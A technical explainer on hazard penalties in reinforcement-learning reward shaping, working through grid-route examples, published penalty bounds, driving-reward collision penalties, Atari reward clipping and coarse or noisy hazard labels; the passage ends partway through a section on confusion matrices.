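# Penalties for hazardous states in reward shaping, and whether potential-based guarantees survive coarse category labels

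## Rewards, hazards and category labels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The task's designer supplies that reward as a number after every action. When some situations are dangerous, such as a robot being at the top of a staircase, designers often mark them as hazards and subtract something from the reward when the agent enters one. The designer must choose how much to subtract, often knowing little more about each hazard than a category label such as "caution" or "danger".

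Such a deduction is a form of reward shaping, which adds an extra signal to a task's own reward during training. Shaping can change which behaviour is best, but some forms provably leave the best behaviour unchanged and affect only how the agent learns it. Both the right kind of shaping and the damage that a coarse or mistaken label can do depend on what the penalty is for.

### The decision process

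The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A state therefore has to include everything that affects what happens next. For a robot in a building, that means its position and perhaps its battery charge.

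A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action if the agent sometimes chooses at random. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards. The return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the eighth move counts for about 48% as much as the same reward on the first. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, and it favors collecting rewards sooner. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as that of any other policy, from every state. A task can have several optimal policies.

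In an example grid, three routes lead from a start to a goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and every other step gives 0. The short route takes 4 moves, so the goal's reward is multiplied by 0.9³ and the return is 7.29. The middle route takes 6 moves and returns 5.90, and the long route takes 8 and returns 4.78. With these rewards, the optimal policy is to take the short route.

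Reaching the goal also ends the episode, so the goal is a terminal state. A fatal hazard is terminal too, and it can lower the agent's return even if the designer assigns it no penalty, because an agent that dies on the way misses the goal's reward of 10. If every further step carries a negative reward, however, dying early can increase the return. Mathematically, a terminal state is equivalent to an absorbing state, one that leads only back to itself and gives zero reward from then on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a harsher variant for unsafe states, in which the agent stays there permanently and receives −C on every step, whatever it does. With γ = 0.9, the return from the unsafe state onwards is −10C.

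### What the hazards cost

A hazard is any state the designer wants the agent to avoid, whether or not the reward penalizes it. Suppose the short route crosses two severe hazards and the middle route crosses two mild ones, in both cases on moves 2 and 3, while the long route crosses none. The agent survives every hazard, but each severe one does 5 damage and each mild one does 0.2, counted on arrival. The damage on moves 2 and 3 has weights of 0.9 and 0.81, which sum to 1.71.

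| Route | Moves | Hazards entered | Return without hazard costs | Discounted hazard cost | Return with true costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | two severe | 7.29 | 8.55 | −1.26 |
| Middle | 6 | two mild | 5.90 | 0.34 | 5.56 |
| Long | 8 | none | 4.78 | 0 | 4.78 |

When the true damage is counted, the middle route is best. Its mild cells do 0.34 in damage, but crossing them saves two moves, which are worth 1.12. The short route gains 1.39 over the middle route by reaching the goal sooner, but it crosses severe cells and incurs 8.21 more in damage. An agent here therefore does best by avoiding the severe hazards and accepting the mild ones, and does worse if it avoids both.

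### Adding to the reward

The base reward R defines the task before any shaping is added. Shaping replaces R with R + F, where the extra reward F may depend on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* defines shaping as a positive or negative increment to the task's own rewards, intended to encourage or discourage behaviours. This definition includes penalties for hazards as well as bonuses for progress.

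Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the classical setting as one where the agent trains on R + F but is evaluated on R alone. This raises the questions of when a solution to the shaped task also solves the original task, and when the shaped task is easier to learn. According to Bahrpeyma, there are established theoretical answers to the first question under specified constructions, but much less theory on the second.

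In the standard cautionary example, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a few states in a row. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and there is no discounting. If each move towards the goal earns an extra 3, a step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so moving back and forth forever earns more than any finite trip to the goal. The agent maximises total reward, including the extra 3 that the designer meant only as a hint about where to go.

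Like a reward, a penalty meant as a hint can mislead the agent by making it give up a route it should take.

### Stating a cost and giving guidance

If the base reward R in the three-route example contains only the 10 at the goal, an agent that learns the task perfectly takes the short route through both severe hazards. That route has the highest return under R, so the fault lies in the reward, which leaves out the harm of the hazards. A penalty added to account for that harm has to change the optimal policy, because the existing optimal policy is the problem. The result should not be judged by R alone, since the short route still has a return of 7.29 under R.

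In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020), the agent receives a negative reward on reaching a hazardous state, which is how the designer communicates that the state is undesirable. *ROSARL* (2023), which pursues safety through the reward function alone, explicitly distinguishes its purpose from that of ordinary shaping, which is to speed up learning of the same optimal policy. *ROSARL* instead looks for rewards at terminal states that minimise unwanted behaviour "irrespective of the original reward function and optimal policy".

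Now suppose that the base reward already deducts 5 for each severe cell and 0.2 for each mild one. The middle route is then optimal without an added penalty. An added penalty can serve only as guidance, by alerting the agent early to deductions it would otherwise discover by incurring them, and it would do harm if it changed the optimal policy.

Early warnings can still be useful. In one grid from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent earns 1 at the goal and loses 1 whenever it slips into lava, so the base reward already penalizes the hazard. An agent trained on this reward without further protection reached a reasonable return but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. (The optimal policy may accept some of that risk, since the penalty for lava is no larger than the reward for the goal.) In another lava grid, from *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning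 Invariance* (2026), 61% of episodes in the first 50,000 steps ended in death, but deaths later became rare.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) addresses tasks in which the agent receives no cost signal until it is already in an unsafe state. A learned predictor estimates the risk p of each state and action, and the agent trains on r − λp, where r is the ordinary reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore begins while the agent can still avoid the unsafe state.

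In practice a single deduction often serves both purposes, and designers do not always separate them. In *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (2026), an agent has to reach a target among sprinklers, each surrounded by a buffer zone. A collision carries a penalty of 2 and ends the episode. Entering the buffer carries a penalty of 0.25, with the stated aim of penalising proximity to hazards as well as collisions. The smaller penalty is therefore intended as a warning, but if passing close to a sprinkler does no harm in itself, it also adds a deduction that the task did not have before, and the agent will weigh it against all its other rewards.

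A designer can tell whether a penalty is for guidance or represents a cost by considering how an agent would behave under an optimal policy for the base reward. If that behaviour would be acceptable, any added penalty guides learning. Otherwise, the penalty must represent a cost, and its size becomes part of the task definition.

### Why labels are coarse

The three-route example assumes that the designer knows the true costs, 5 and 0.2. In practice, designers usually have only a category label that places each state in one of a few classes of danger, and many different states share a label.

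One source of such labels is a detector that outputs classes. The risk predictor in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* outputs a probability instead, but only the probability that a state and action belong to the unsafe class. This estimates how likely trouble is and doesn't measure how bad it would be, so a scrape and a wreck can both receive a value of 0.8.

People also tend to judge harms in classes. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watches an agent play video games and decides which actions to block. Those decisions define the class of catastrophic actions, and the agent is penalised for every action in it. The person makes only yes-or-no judgements, presumably because finer ones would be too hard to make while a game is running. A scale with three or five steps would carry more information, though each step would still cover a range of harms.

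*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) applies the same practice to a language model for emotional-support conversations. The paper classes certain conversation states as high-risk. In all of these states, the model receives a positive reward if its response follows a safety strategy and a fixed penalty, P_risk, if it does not. The penalty is the same even though a bad response could harm the person much more in one high-risk conversation than in another.

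Even with good labels, someone has to decide how large each penalty should be, and the right sizes are generally unknown. Sometimes designers can at least agree on an order. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ranks the penalties for labelled regions so that the agent will accept a lesser hazard to escape a greater one. Each step up the ranking has to be large enough to preserve the order, but the multiplier that ensures this depends on a quantity that is unknown in a learning setting. Another approach is to try several values. For a comparison method, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) subtracts a constant for each broken rule, using whichever of six sizes from 0.1 to 1.0 led to the fewest violations. This is a reasonable way to tune a method, but it bases the penalty on training results rather than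 on an estimate of harm.

In the three-route example, a detector with a single "danger" class would put the same label on all four hazard cells, even though their true costs differ by a factor of 25.

### Two ways to use a label

A designer can turn such labels into a shaping reward in two ways. One is a direct penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward each time the agent enters a state with a given label. The penalty threshold is the smallest such penalty at which every optimal policy avoids the hazard as far as the task allows.

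The alternative is to treat the labels as a potential. A potential, written Φ, assigns a number to each state, and in this case all states with the same label get the same number. The agent then receives, for a move from state s to state s', the extra reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who looked in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* for changes to the reward that leave a task's optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. A direct penalty depends only on the label of the state the agent enters, while a potential-based reward also depends on the label of the state it leaves. If "danger" states have a negative potential and "safe" states have a potential of zero, the agent loses reward when it moves from safety into danger and gains reward when it moves back.

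## How large a direct penalty must be

A direct penalty works by making the hazardous way of doing a task worth less to the agent than a safe way. The penalty needed depends on how much the agent gains by crossing the hazard, and therefore on the goal's reward, the length of the detour and the discount factor.

### The switch between two routes

Take the example grid without its middle route, which leaves the short route through two hazard cells and the long route around them. The base reward and the discount factor of 0.9 stay the same, but the designer now subtracts a penalty p each time the agent enters a hazard cell. The two penalties have a combined discount weight of 1.71, so the returns are:

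Short route: 7.29 − 1.71p

Long route: 4.783

Without a penalty, the short route returns 2.507 more than the long route. A penalty of p lowers the short route's return by 1.71p, so the long route becomes better when p exceeds about 1.47. With p = 1, the short route returns 5.58 and is still optimal. With p = 2, it returns 3.87, and the agent takes the long route.

This calculation doesn't include the harm that the hazards do. If the goal were worth 100, the agent would switch at a penalty of 14.7, even with the same hazards. If γ were 0.99, the agent would lose much less by arriving late, and a penalty of 0.2 would be enough.

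The required penalty also depends on where the agent is, if it can turn back. One move down the short route, the goal is three moves ahead but nine moves away if the agent turns back, which it does only if p exceeds 2.00. In the first hazard cell, it has already received one penalty and the goal is two moves ahead, so it turns back only if p exceeds 5.13. An agent that always begins at the start and never slips is never in either position, and 1.47 is enough for it. But an optimal policy has to be optimal from every state, so the penalty threshold for the whole grid is 5.13.

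### A bound from the range of rewards

This calculation requires the designer to know every route and its return. Without that knowledge, the designer can still choose a penalty large enough for the worst case. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* derives such a penalty for the setting described earlier, in which an unsafe state traps the agent and gives it a penalty of C on every later step.

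Some states make a violation unavoidable even though they are not violations themselves. For example, a car may be too close to a pedestrian and moving too fast to stop in time. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to one of these states. Let H be the largest number of steps between an unsafe action and the violation that follows, and let all ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

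After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps and then pay C forever. Its return is at most

(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, and at worst it collects r_min on every step. Its return is at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if this second figure exceeds the first, and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

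The table applies the formula to rewards between 0 and 1. Since the agent receives the penalty C on every step after the violation, the last column gives the equivalent single penalty, C/(1 − γ).

| γ | H | C per step must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.052 | 5.2 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |

With H = 10, an agent can earn a reward of up to 10 before the violation occurs, while the worst safe behaviour earns nothing. The penalty must cancel that reward even after being discounted over ten steps, so heavier discounting requires a larger penalty.

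The bound is often far larger than a task needs because it assumes the best possible outcome for the unsafe action and the worst for the safe one. If the hazards in the example grid were fatal, an agent on the short route would die on move 2, before reaching the goal, so the long route would be optimal without any penalty. With rewards from 0 to 10 and H = 1, the formula still requires C above 1.11 per step, or a single penalty of 11.1.

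The paper builds the bound into a training algorithm that learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate a short way ahead. The algorithm recomputes C after every episode from the lowest and highest rewards observed so far, but the designer has to guess H. In experiments on simulated walking and running robots with γ = 0.99, the researchers tried H values of 5 and 10 and found 10 slightly better. Their agents matched or beat the returns of several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations.

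All of this assumes that an action always has the same result. An appendix outlines an extension to random outcomes, but its algebra doesn't work. The appendix calls an action irrecoverable if the chance of an eventual violation is at least some threshold, and assumes that such an action causes a violation within H steps with probability at least q. To isolate C, it divides an inequality by qγ^H minus the threshold. But the appendix also notes that q cannot exceed the threshold, so the divisor is negative and dividing by it reverses the inequality. This turns the supposed minimum for C into a maximum.

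### Why a finite penalty is enough

Both calculations so far give a finite penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a sufficient finite penalty exists in general for deterministic systems, provided that the agent fails within a bounded time once failure is unavoidable. The paper divides states into viable ones, from which the agent can avoid failure forever, and the rest, from which it will fail whatever it does. A single penalty applies when the agent fails.

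Their proof uses the fact that an agent that stays in viable states never incurs the penalty. Raising the penalty therefore lowers the value of behaviour that ends in failure without changing the value of safe behaviour. Once the penalty is large enough, every unsafe action is worse than every safe one, and the optimal policies are exactly those that collect the most reward while never failing. Raising the penalty further doesn't change them.

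For discrete steps, a sufficient penalty is any p above

p* = [R_U(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_low] / γ^T.

T is the longest time the agent can delay failure once failure is unavoidable, and R_U is the highest reward available in that time. R_out is the highest reward for an action that leads outside the viable states, and R_in is the lowest reward for an action that leads to a viable state. V_low is the return of the best safe behaviour from the worst viable state.

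If the designer knows only the range of rewards, these terms give nearly the same bound as before. With H = T + 1, p* equals the single-penalty form of the earlier condition plus one extra r_max, because here the agent can still collect an ordinary reward when it fails. The longer formula is useful because it shows how a designer could lower the required penalty.

The division by γ^T has the largest effect. Massiani and colleagues illustrate it with a robot on a shelf and a deliberately bad reward. The robot loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf, unless it is parked at the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the edge. It is penalized when it hits the floor. The formula is exact in this example. The penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one planning horizon (the time over which the weight of a reward drops to 37%), and 39 if it lasts three. Massiani and colleagues therefore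 advise penalizing the earlier state when one doomed state leads to another.

The rewards for the task itself matter too. In their second example, a simplified satellite has to hold a certain distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range, and γ is 0.6. They compare three ways of rewarding it:

- If the satellite earns 1 for sitting exactly at the target and nothing otherwise, any penalty above zero is enough. It can always reach the target safely, and failing earns it nothing.
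- If it earns 1 anywhere near the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be about 111. The satellite can now collect reward while hurtling through the target zone towards a crash.
- If it loses 1 for moving fast, plus a small charge for using its thruster, the penalty has to be about 136. Some safe states now have low values because the satellite must pay to get out of them.

The hazard is the same each time, so a designer who finds that a task needs an enormous penalty might do better to look at the other rewards first.

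### Random outcomes and the Minmax penalty

When the results of actions are partly random, the agent may be unable to avoid a hazard with certainty. *ROSARL* proposes the Minmax penalty, which is meant to minimize the chance of reaching the hazard. The penalty applies to undiscounted tasks where every unsafe state ends the episode, and the paper builds it from two properties of the environment.

The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end it. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. It is the smallest gap in safety between any two different policies, where the gap is the difference between their chances of ending safely, measured in the state where that difference is largest. Controllability is 1 in the paper's deterministic case and shrinks towards 0 as outcomes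 become more random. As written, the definition gives 0 whenever two policies are equally safe, as when two harmless paths lead to the same goal. Excluding such pairs fixes this, and the proof doesn't need them.

The reward on entering an unsafe state should then be anything below

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / controllability},

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. A long episode gives the agent more to gain by taking a risk, so a larger diameter calls for a larger penalty. Low controllability does too, because if the safer policy cuts the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points, the agent saves only a tenth of the penalty by following it.

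The paper's example is a chain of four states. From the start, one action leads straight to an unsafe terminal state, and the other leads to a middle state and then to the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the reward is 0 after the episode ends. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the optimal policy goes there, because the total reward is −1, compared with −2 for the safe path. The diameter is 2 and controllability is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 2, which is exactly where the optimal policy switches.

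Now suppose each action at the start has the other action's effect a quarter of the time, and the last move to the goal fails with the same probability. The agent can get stuck in the middle state, losing 1 per attempt, which makes the unsafe end more attractive. The optimal policy now switches from the unsafe end to the goal at a penalty of 2.33. Controllability falls to 0.5 and the Minmax penalty rises to 4, which is sufficient but larger than necessary. A penalty based on the diameter alone would still be 2, which is too small.

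This example also casts doubt on part (ii) of the paper's main theorem. Part (i) states that a penalty larger than the Minmax penalty makes every optimal policy as safe as possible, and part (ii) states that a smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards. But in the chain with slips, the optimal policy is already the safer one at a penalty of 3, which is below the Minmax penalty of 4.

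An even simpler case, with one state and two exits, shows that part (ii) is false as stated. The safe exit is worth +1 and the unsafe exit −1. The diameter and controllability are both 1, so the bound on the unsafe reward is −2. Part (ii) implies that an unsafe reward of −1.5 would make the unsafe exit optimal, but the safe exit is still optimal because +1 is greater than −1.5. The Minmax penalty is exact in some tasks, such as the chain without slips, and larger than necessary in others.

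Computing the diameter and controllability requires knowing how every policy behaves, so *ROSARL* estimates the penalty during learning. The agent tracks the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, all starting from 0. The current penalty is either the lowest reward or the lowest value minus the highest value, whichever is more negative. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward there with this penalty. The algorithm treats controllability as 1. In a random environment, repeated accidents are supposed to compensate for this, since each one lowers the value estimates and so enlarges the penalty.

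The paper tests this first on a grid with lava next to the starting position. The agent gains 1 at the goal and loses 0.1 per step, and on a quarter of its moves a random action replaces the one it chose. In 70 runs of 10,000 episodes, the researchers compared the learned penalty with fixed ones between 0 and 5. Small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When they raised the chance of a random action from 0 to 0.5, the learned penalty grew, but so did the failure rate, since no penalty can prevent a random first move into the lava.

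The second test uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot steers across a plane to a goal among hazards, and the researchers made every collision end the episode with a reward of −1. Over 10 runs, they compared the learned penalty with an ordinary learning algorithm and with two algorithms that keep a separate safety cost under a limit, here set to zero. Robots trained with any of these three algorithms kept colliding often. With the learned penalty, the robot failed far less often but earned lower returns, because it was rewarded for moving towards the goal and now took detours.

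These tests support the method as a practical rule, but they don't confirm the bound. The algorithm never measures controllability, and in the robot tasks its value estimates come from a neural network. The results show that a penalty scaled to the agent's own estimates can work much better than a fixed −1 in a task where the robot can earn far more reward than the fixed penalty takes away.

### When ending the episode pays

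Designers often penalize the agent for every step to encourage speed. Entering a fatal hazard can then become a way to avoid further step penalties, as in the chain example.

In the example grid, suppose the hazards are fatal and every move gives a reward of −2. The long route reaches the goal in eight moves and returns 4.78 − 11.39 = −6.61. Walking into the first hazard takes two moves and returns −3.80, so the agent does better by dying, even though the hazard itself gives no reward. The long route becomes better only if the hazard penalty is above 3.12. If each move gave a reward of −1 instead, the long route would return −0.91 and dying would return −1.90, so no penalty would be necessary.

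A penalty for each step spent in a hazard can do the same. Suppose an agent is inside a "caution" zone that takes five more moves to cross, with a penalty of 2 per move. Reaching the goal on the far side gives a reward of 4, while a collision gives a penalty of 5 and ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, crossing returns −6 and colliding returns −5, so the agent prefers to collide, even though the designer added the per-step penalty to prevent collisions.

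The general bounds already include this effect. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the required single penalty is 10.6 if rewards range from 0 to 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they range from −1 to 0, raises it to 110.6. The differences between rewards stay the same, but the worst safe behaviour now loses 1 per step forever, and the penalty must make failure worse than that.

Standard simulated walking tasks give the robot a constant bonus for every step on which it hasn't fallen. This bonus raises the value of safe states, so a smaller penalty for falling is enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* removed the bonus from its test tasks because it already encodes part of the safety objective, but that makes it useful to a designer who simply wants a robot that stays upright. The bonus can backfire if the robot keeps collecting it after a fall has become unavoidable.

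### What published collision penalties imply

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual crash penalty for driving agents as a fixed negative reward that the designer sets by hand. Some designs scale the penalty with the damage or the car's speed at impact, which gives some basis for its size.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised a way to check penalty sizes. They examined ten published reward functions in detail and could estimate returns for nine. For each of the nine, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

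One of these reward functions comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It adds 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a 1 km trip, Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 501 for crashing halfway, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving. The collision penalty would have to increase by more than 501 for staying parked to have a higher return than crashing.

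The two reward functions that passed this test went through a second one. Suppose a car completes a trip with probability p and crashes halfway otherwise. At some value of p, driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Here G is the undiscounted return of each outcome. At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips per crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. Multiplying this total by the length of a trip gives the distance driven per collision. Under the reward function, a car that crashes less often than this is worth putting on the road.

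One of the two reward functions is for crossing intersections. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step. The estimated returns are 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. The break-even probability of success, p, is therefore 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, which means about five successful crossings per crash. Since each crossing is about 20 metres long, a car that crashes every 0.11 km has the same expected return as one that waits.

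The other belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, whose collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a speed of v metres per second. That is over 2,300 at the system's average speed, and it looks severe. But the break-even p is 0.962 on trips of 40 metres, which comes to one collision every 1.02 km. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71, apparently by mistake. Its own formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to the reported 1.02 km.)

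Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. A car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drivers do would still be acceptable under the stricter of the two reward functions. These figures rest on assumed trip lengths and speeds, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But even a tenfold error in the assumptions would not eliminate the difference.

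The same equation can be used to calculate the penalty from an acceptable crash rate, which regulators and the public can debate. For example, a rate 2,000 times lower than one crash per 1.02 km is roughly one per 2,000 km. For the CARLA reward to break even at that rate on trips of 1 km, the collision penalty would have to be about 2 million, in a task where each metre of progress gives a reward of 1.

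In practice, designers seem to have worked backward from the agent's behavior. Knox and colleagues heard from the researchers behind eight of the papers, and all eight teams had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Such tuning favors small penalties, because large ones make learning harder.

### What too large a penalty costs

If some behaviour avoids the hazard with certainty, a penalty far above the threshold gives the same optimal policies as one just above it. However, Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems during learning, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* reports that agents trained with C fixed by hand at larger values had fewer violations but took longer to learn the task.

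In the extreme case, the agent gives up on the task. A driving agent crashes often at the start of training because it can't drive yet. If each crash carries a penalty of 2 million, the agent correctly learns that standing still is much better than driving with its present skill. It then stops gathering the experience it would need to improve. Standing still is not optimal, since a skilled driver would get more reward, but the agent may never find that out.

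When a hazard occurs by chance, refusing to move can be the optimal policy. Suppose a route leads to a goal worth 10 but carries a 5% risk of a fatal hazard with penalty p, and the agent can instead stay where it is for a reward of 0. Without discounting, the route is worth 9.5 − 0.05p, so the agent should refuse to move once p exceeds 190. If the true harm is that great, refusing is the right decision. But if the true harm is 50, the route is worth 7, and a designer who sets p to 1,000 to be safe will get an agent that should move but doesn't. More training won't help, because refusing is optimal under the penalty the designer chose.

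An oversized penalty is therefore harmless to the optimal policy only when the agent can avoid the hazard completely. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to damage performance when no policy can rule out failure, and suggest limiting the risk directly instead.

For an agent that has merely stopped exploring, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty in stages. In the staged approach, the designer first chooses a penalty that reflects how bad a collision would be in the real world. Training begins with a much smaller penalty, so that early mistakes don't discourage exploration, and the penalty rises to its full value as the agent improves. The reduced penalty only guides learning, and by the end of training the agent is learning the task the designer intended.

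## What coarse or wrong labels do to direct penalties

The thresholds so far assume correct labels, which mark both hazard cells on the short route and nothing on the long one. Real labels put different harms into one class, miss some hazards and flag safe ground. Some of these faults only raise the penalty the designer needs, but with others, no penalty of any size leads the agent to the best route.

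### Mild and severe hazards under one label

Put the middle route back into the example grid. A detector with a single "danger" class gives its two mild cells (0.2 damage each) and the short route's two severe ones (5 each) the same penalty p, so the agent compares these returns:

Short route: 7.29 − 1.71p

Middle route: 5.90 − 1.71p

Long route: 4.78

The penalty subtracts the same amount from the short and middle routes, so the short one stays ahead by 1.39 whatever p is. The agent takes the short route when p is below about 1.47 and the long route when p is above that. It never takes the middle route, which is the best of the three when the true damage is counted.

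Once the true damage is included, a penalty that is too small loses 6.82 compared with the middle route, while one that is too large loses only 0.78. A designer who has only one label should therefore set the penalty based on the severe cells and accept the detour.

A penalty equal to the average damage of the labelled cells can be too small to keep the agent out of the severe ones. If one labelled cell in ten is severe, the average is 0.68, below the 1.47 needed, and the agent walks through both severe cells. The average is high enough only if more than about 26% of the labelled cells are severe. It would match the expected damage if the agent entered labelled cells at random, but the agent chooses cells that save time.

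A single label can also work by luck. Suppose the middle route crosses just one mild cell, on move 4. Its return is then 5.90 − 0.73p, and any penalty p between 1.41 and 1.54 makes it optimal, because it now crosses fewer labelled cells than the short route. The same penalty would also send the agent through a single severe cell on move 4, since the label doesn't distinguish mild cells from severe ones.

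### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Atari video games provide a large test of what happens when rewards of different sizes are given the same value, although most of these rewards are points gained rather than penalties. DQN, an algorithm introduced in 2015, learned to play dozens of these games with the same settings. Scores differ enormously between games, so DQN clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Most nonzero rewards in these games lie outside that range, so the agent receives little more than −1, 0 and 1.

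Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that clipping rewards changes the objective, so the agent maximises how often it scores instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, they say, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost 100 to 1,600, but after clipping each is worth 1.

One agent trained on clipped rewards and another on the real scores. The second agent used Pop-Art, which rescales the values a neural network has to predict without changing the rewards. It learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the clipped agent, which did not favor ghosts over pellets.

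Over all 57 games, however, the advantage was uneven. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of them, and the median improvement was only 0.4% on a scale normalised to human play. In Time Pilot it did worse, because it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and advances the game to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. The Pop-Art agent therefore did worse despite its more accurate rewards, partly because its objective still gave too little weight to later ones.

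*Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that clipping has worked well because many Atari games are designed in a way that suits collecting many rewards regardless of their size. A designer who clips penalties can't rely on a similar fit. If a scrape has a penalty of −1 and a wreck has a penalty of −1,000, clipping makes both −1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the scrape.

Designers clip rewards because rewards of very different sizes are hard to learn from. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent learned all 57 games. Without Pop-Art's rescaling, its median score was barely 60% of human level with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped ones. With Pop-Art, it reached 110% with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. An agent can therefore learn from penalties of very different sizes if the algorithm rescales them, so the designer doesn't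 have to clip them first.

### Penalties in the right order but badly spaced

A detector with two classes can apply a penalty m to mild cells and s to severe ones. The middle route then beats the long one if 1.71m is less than 1.12, so m must be below about 0.66. It beats the short one if 1.71(s − m) is more than 1.39, so s must exceed m by more than about 0.81. The middle route is the best of the three only if both conditions hold.

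| Mild penalty | Severe penalty | Short route | Middle route | Long route | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.87 | 4.19 | 4.78 | Long |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.58 | 5.05 | 4.78 | Short |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.73 | 5.05 | 4.78 | Middle |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.87 | 5.56 | 4.78 | Middle |

All four rows rank the hazards correctly, but two of them produce the wrong route. With a mild penalty of 1 and a severe penalty of 2, the agent is too cautious, and halving both makes it reckless. No scale satisfies both conditions when the severe penalty is exactly twice the mild one. The ratio has to be at least about 2.24.

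A designer can easily make this mistake by numbering the classes 0, 1 and 2 and subtracting the number from the reward. This assumes that the step from "caution" to "danger" is as large as the step from "safe" to "caution", which the people who assigned the labels may not have intended.

The penalties don't have to match the true damage, though. With a mild penalty of 0.2, any severe penalty above 1.01 gives the right route, even though a severe cell does 5 damage. The mild penalty must be set more carefully, because the agent should accept that hazard for only a small saving.

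In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulation on nine deliberately faulty rewards and scored them on the intended ones. Four of the faulty rewards covered the right considerations but gave one too little weight: acceleration or lane changes in traffic control, health costs in an epidemic, and jerky movement in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers also varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

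They report that the intended reward fell in only one of these four cases, the one that underpenalized lane changes. In Riverraid, however, when they trained an agent for longer on a reward that underpenalized jerky movement, its score on the intended reward rose at first and then fell.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

A confusion matrix describes how often a detector mistakes one class for another. The entry C(j, k) is the probability that a state of true class j receives label k. If label k carries a penalty p_k, the average penalty for entering a state of class j is

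p̄_j = Σ_k C(j, k) p_k.

If the detector's errors are independent across visits and the agent can't predict them, only the average penalty matters. The agent maximises expected return, so a penalty of 2 applied 70% of the time has the same effect on expected return as a penalty of 1.4 applied every time.

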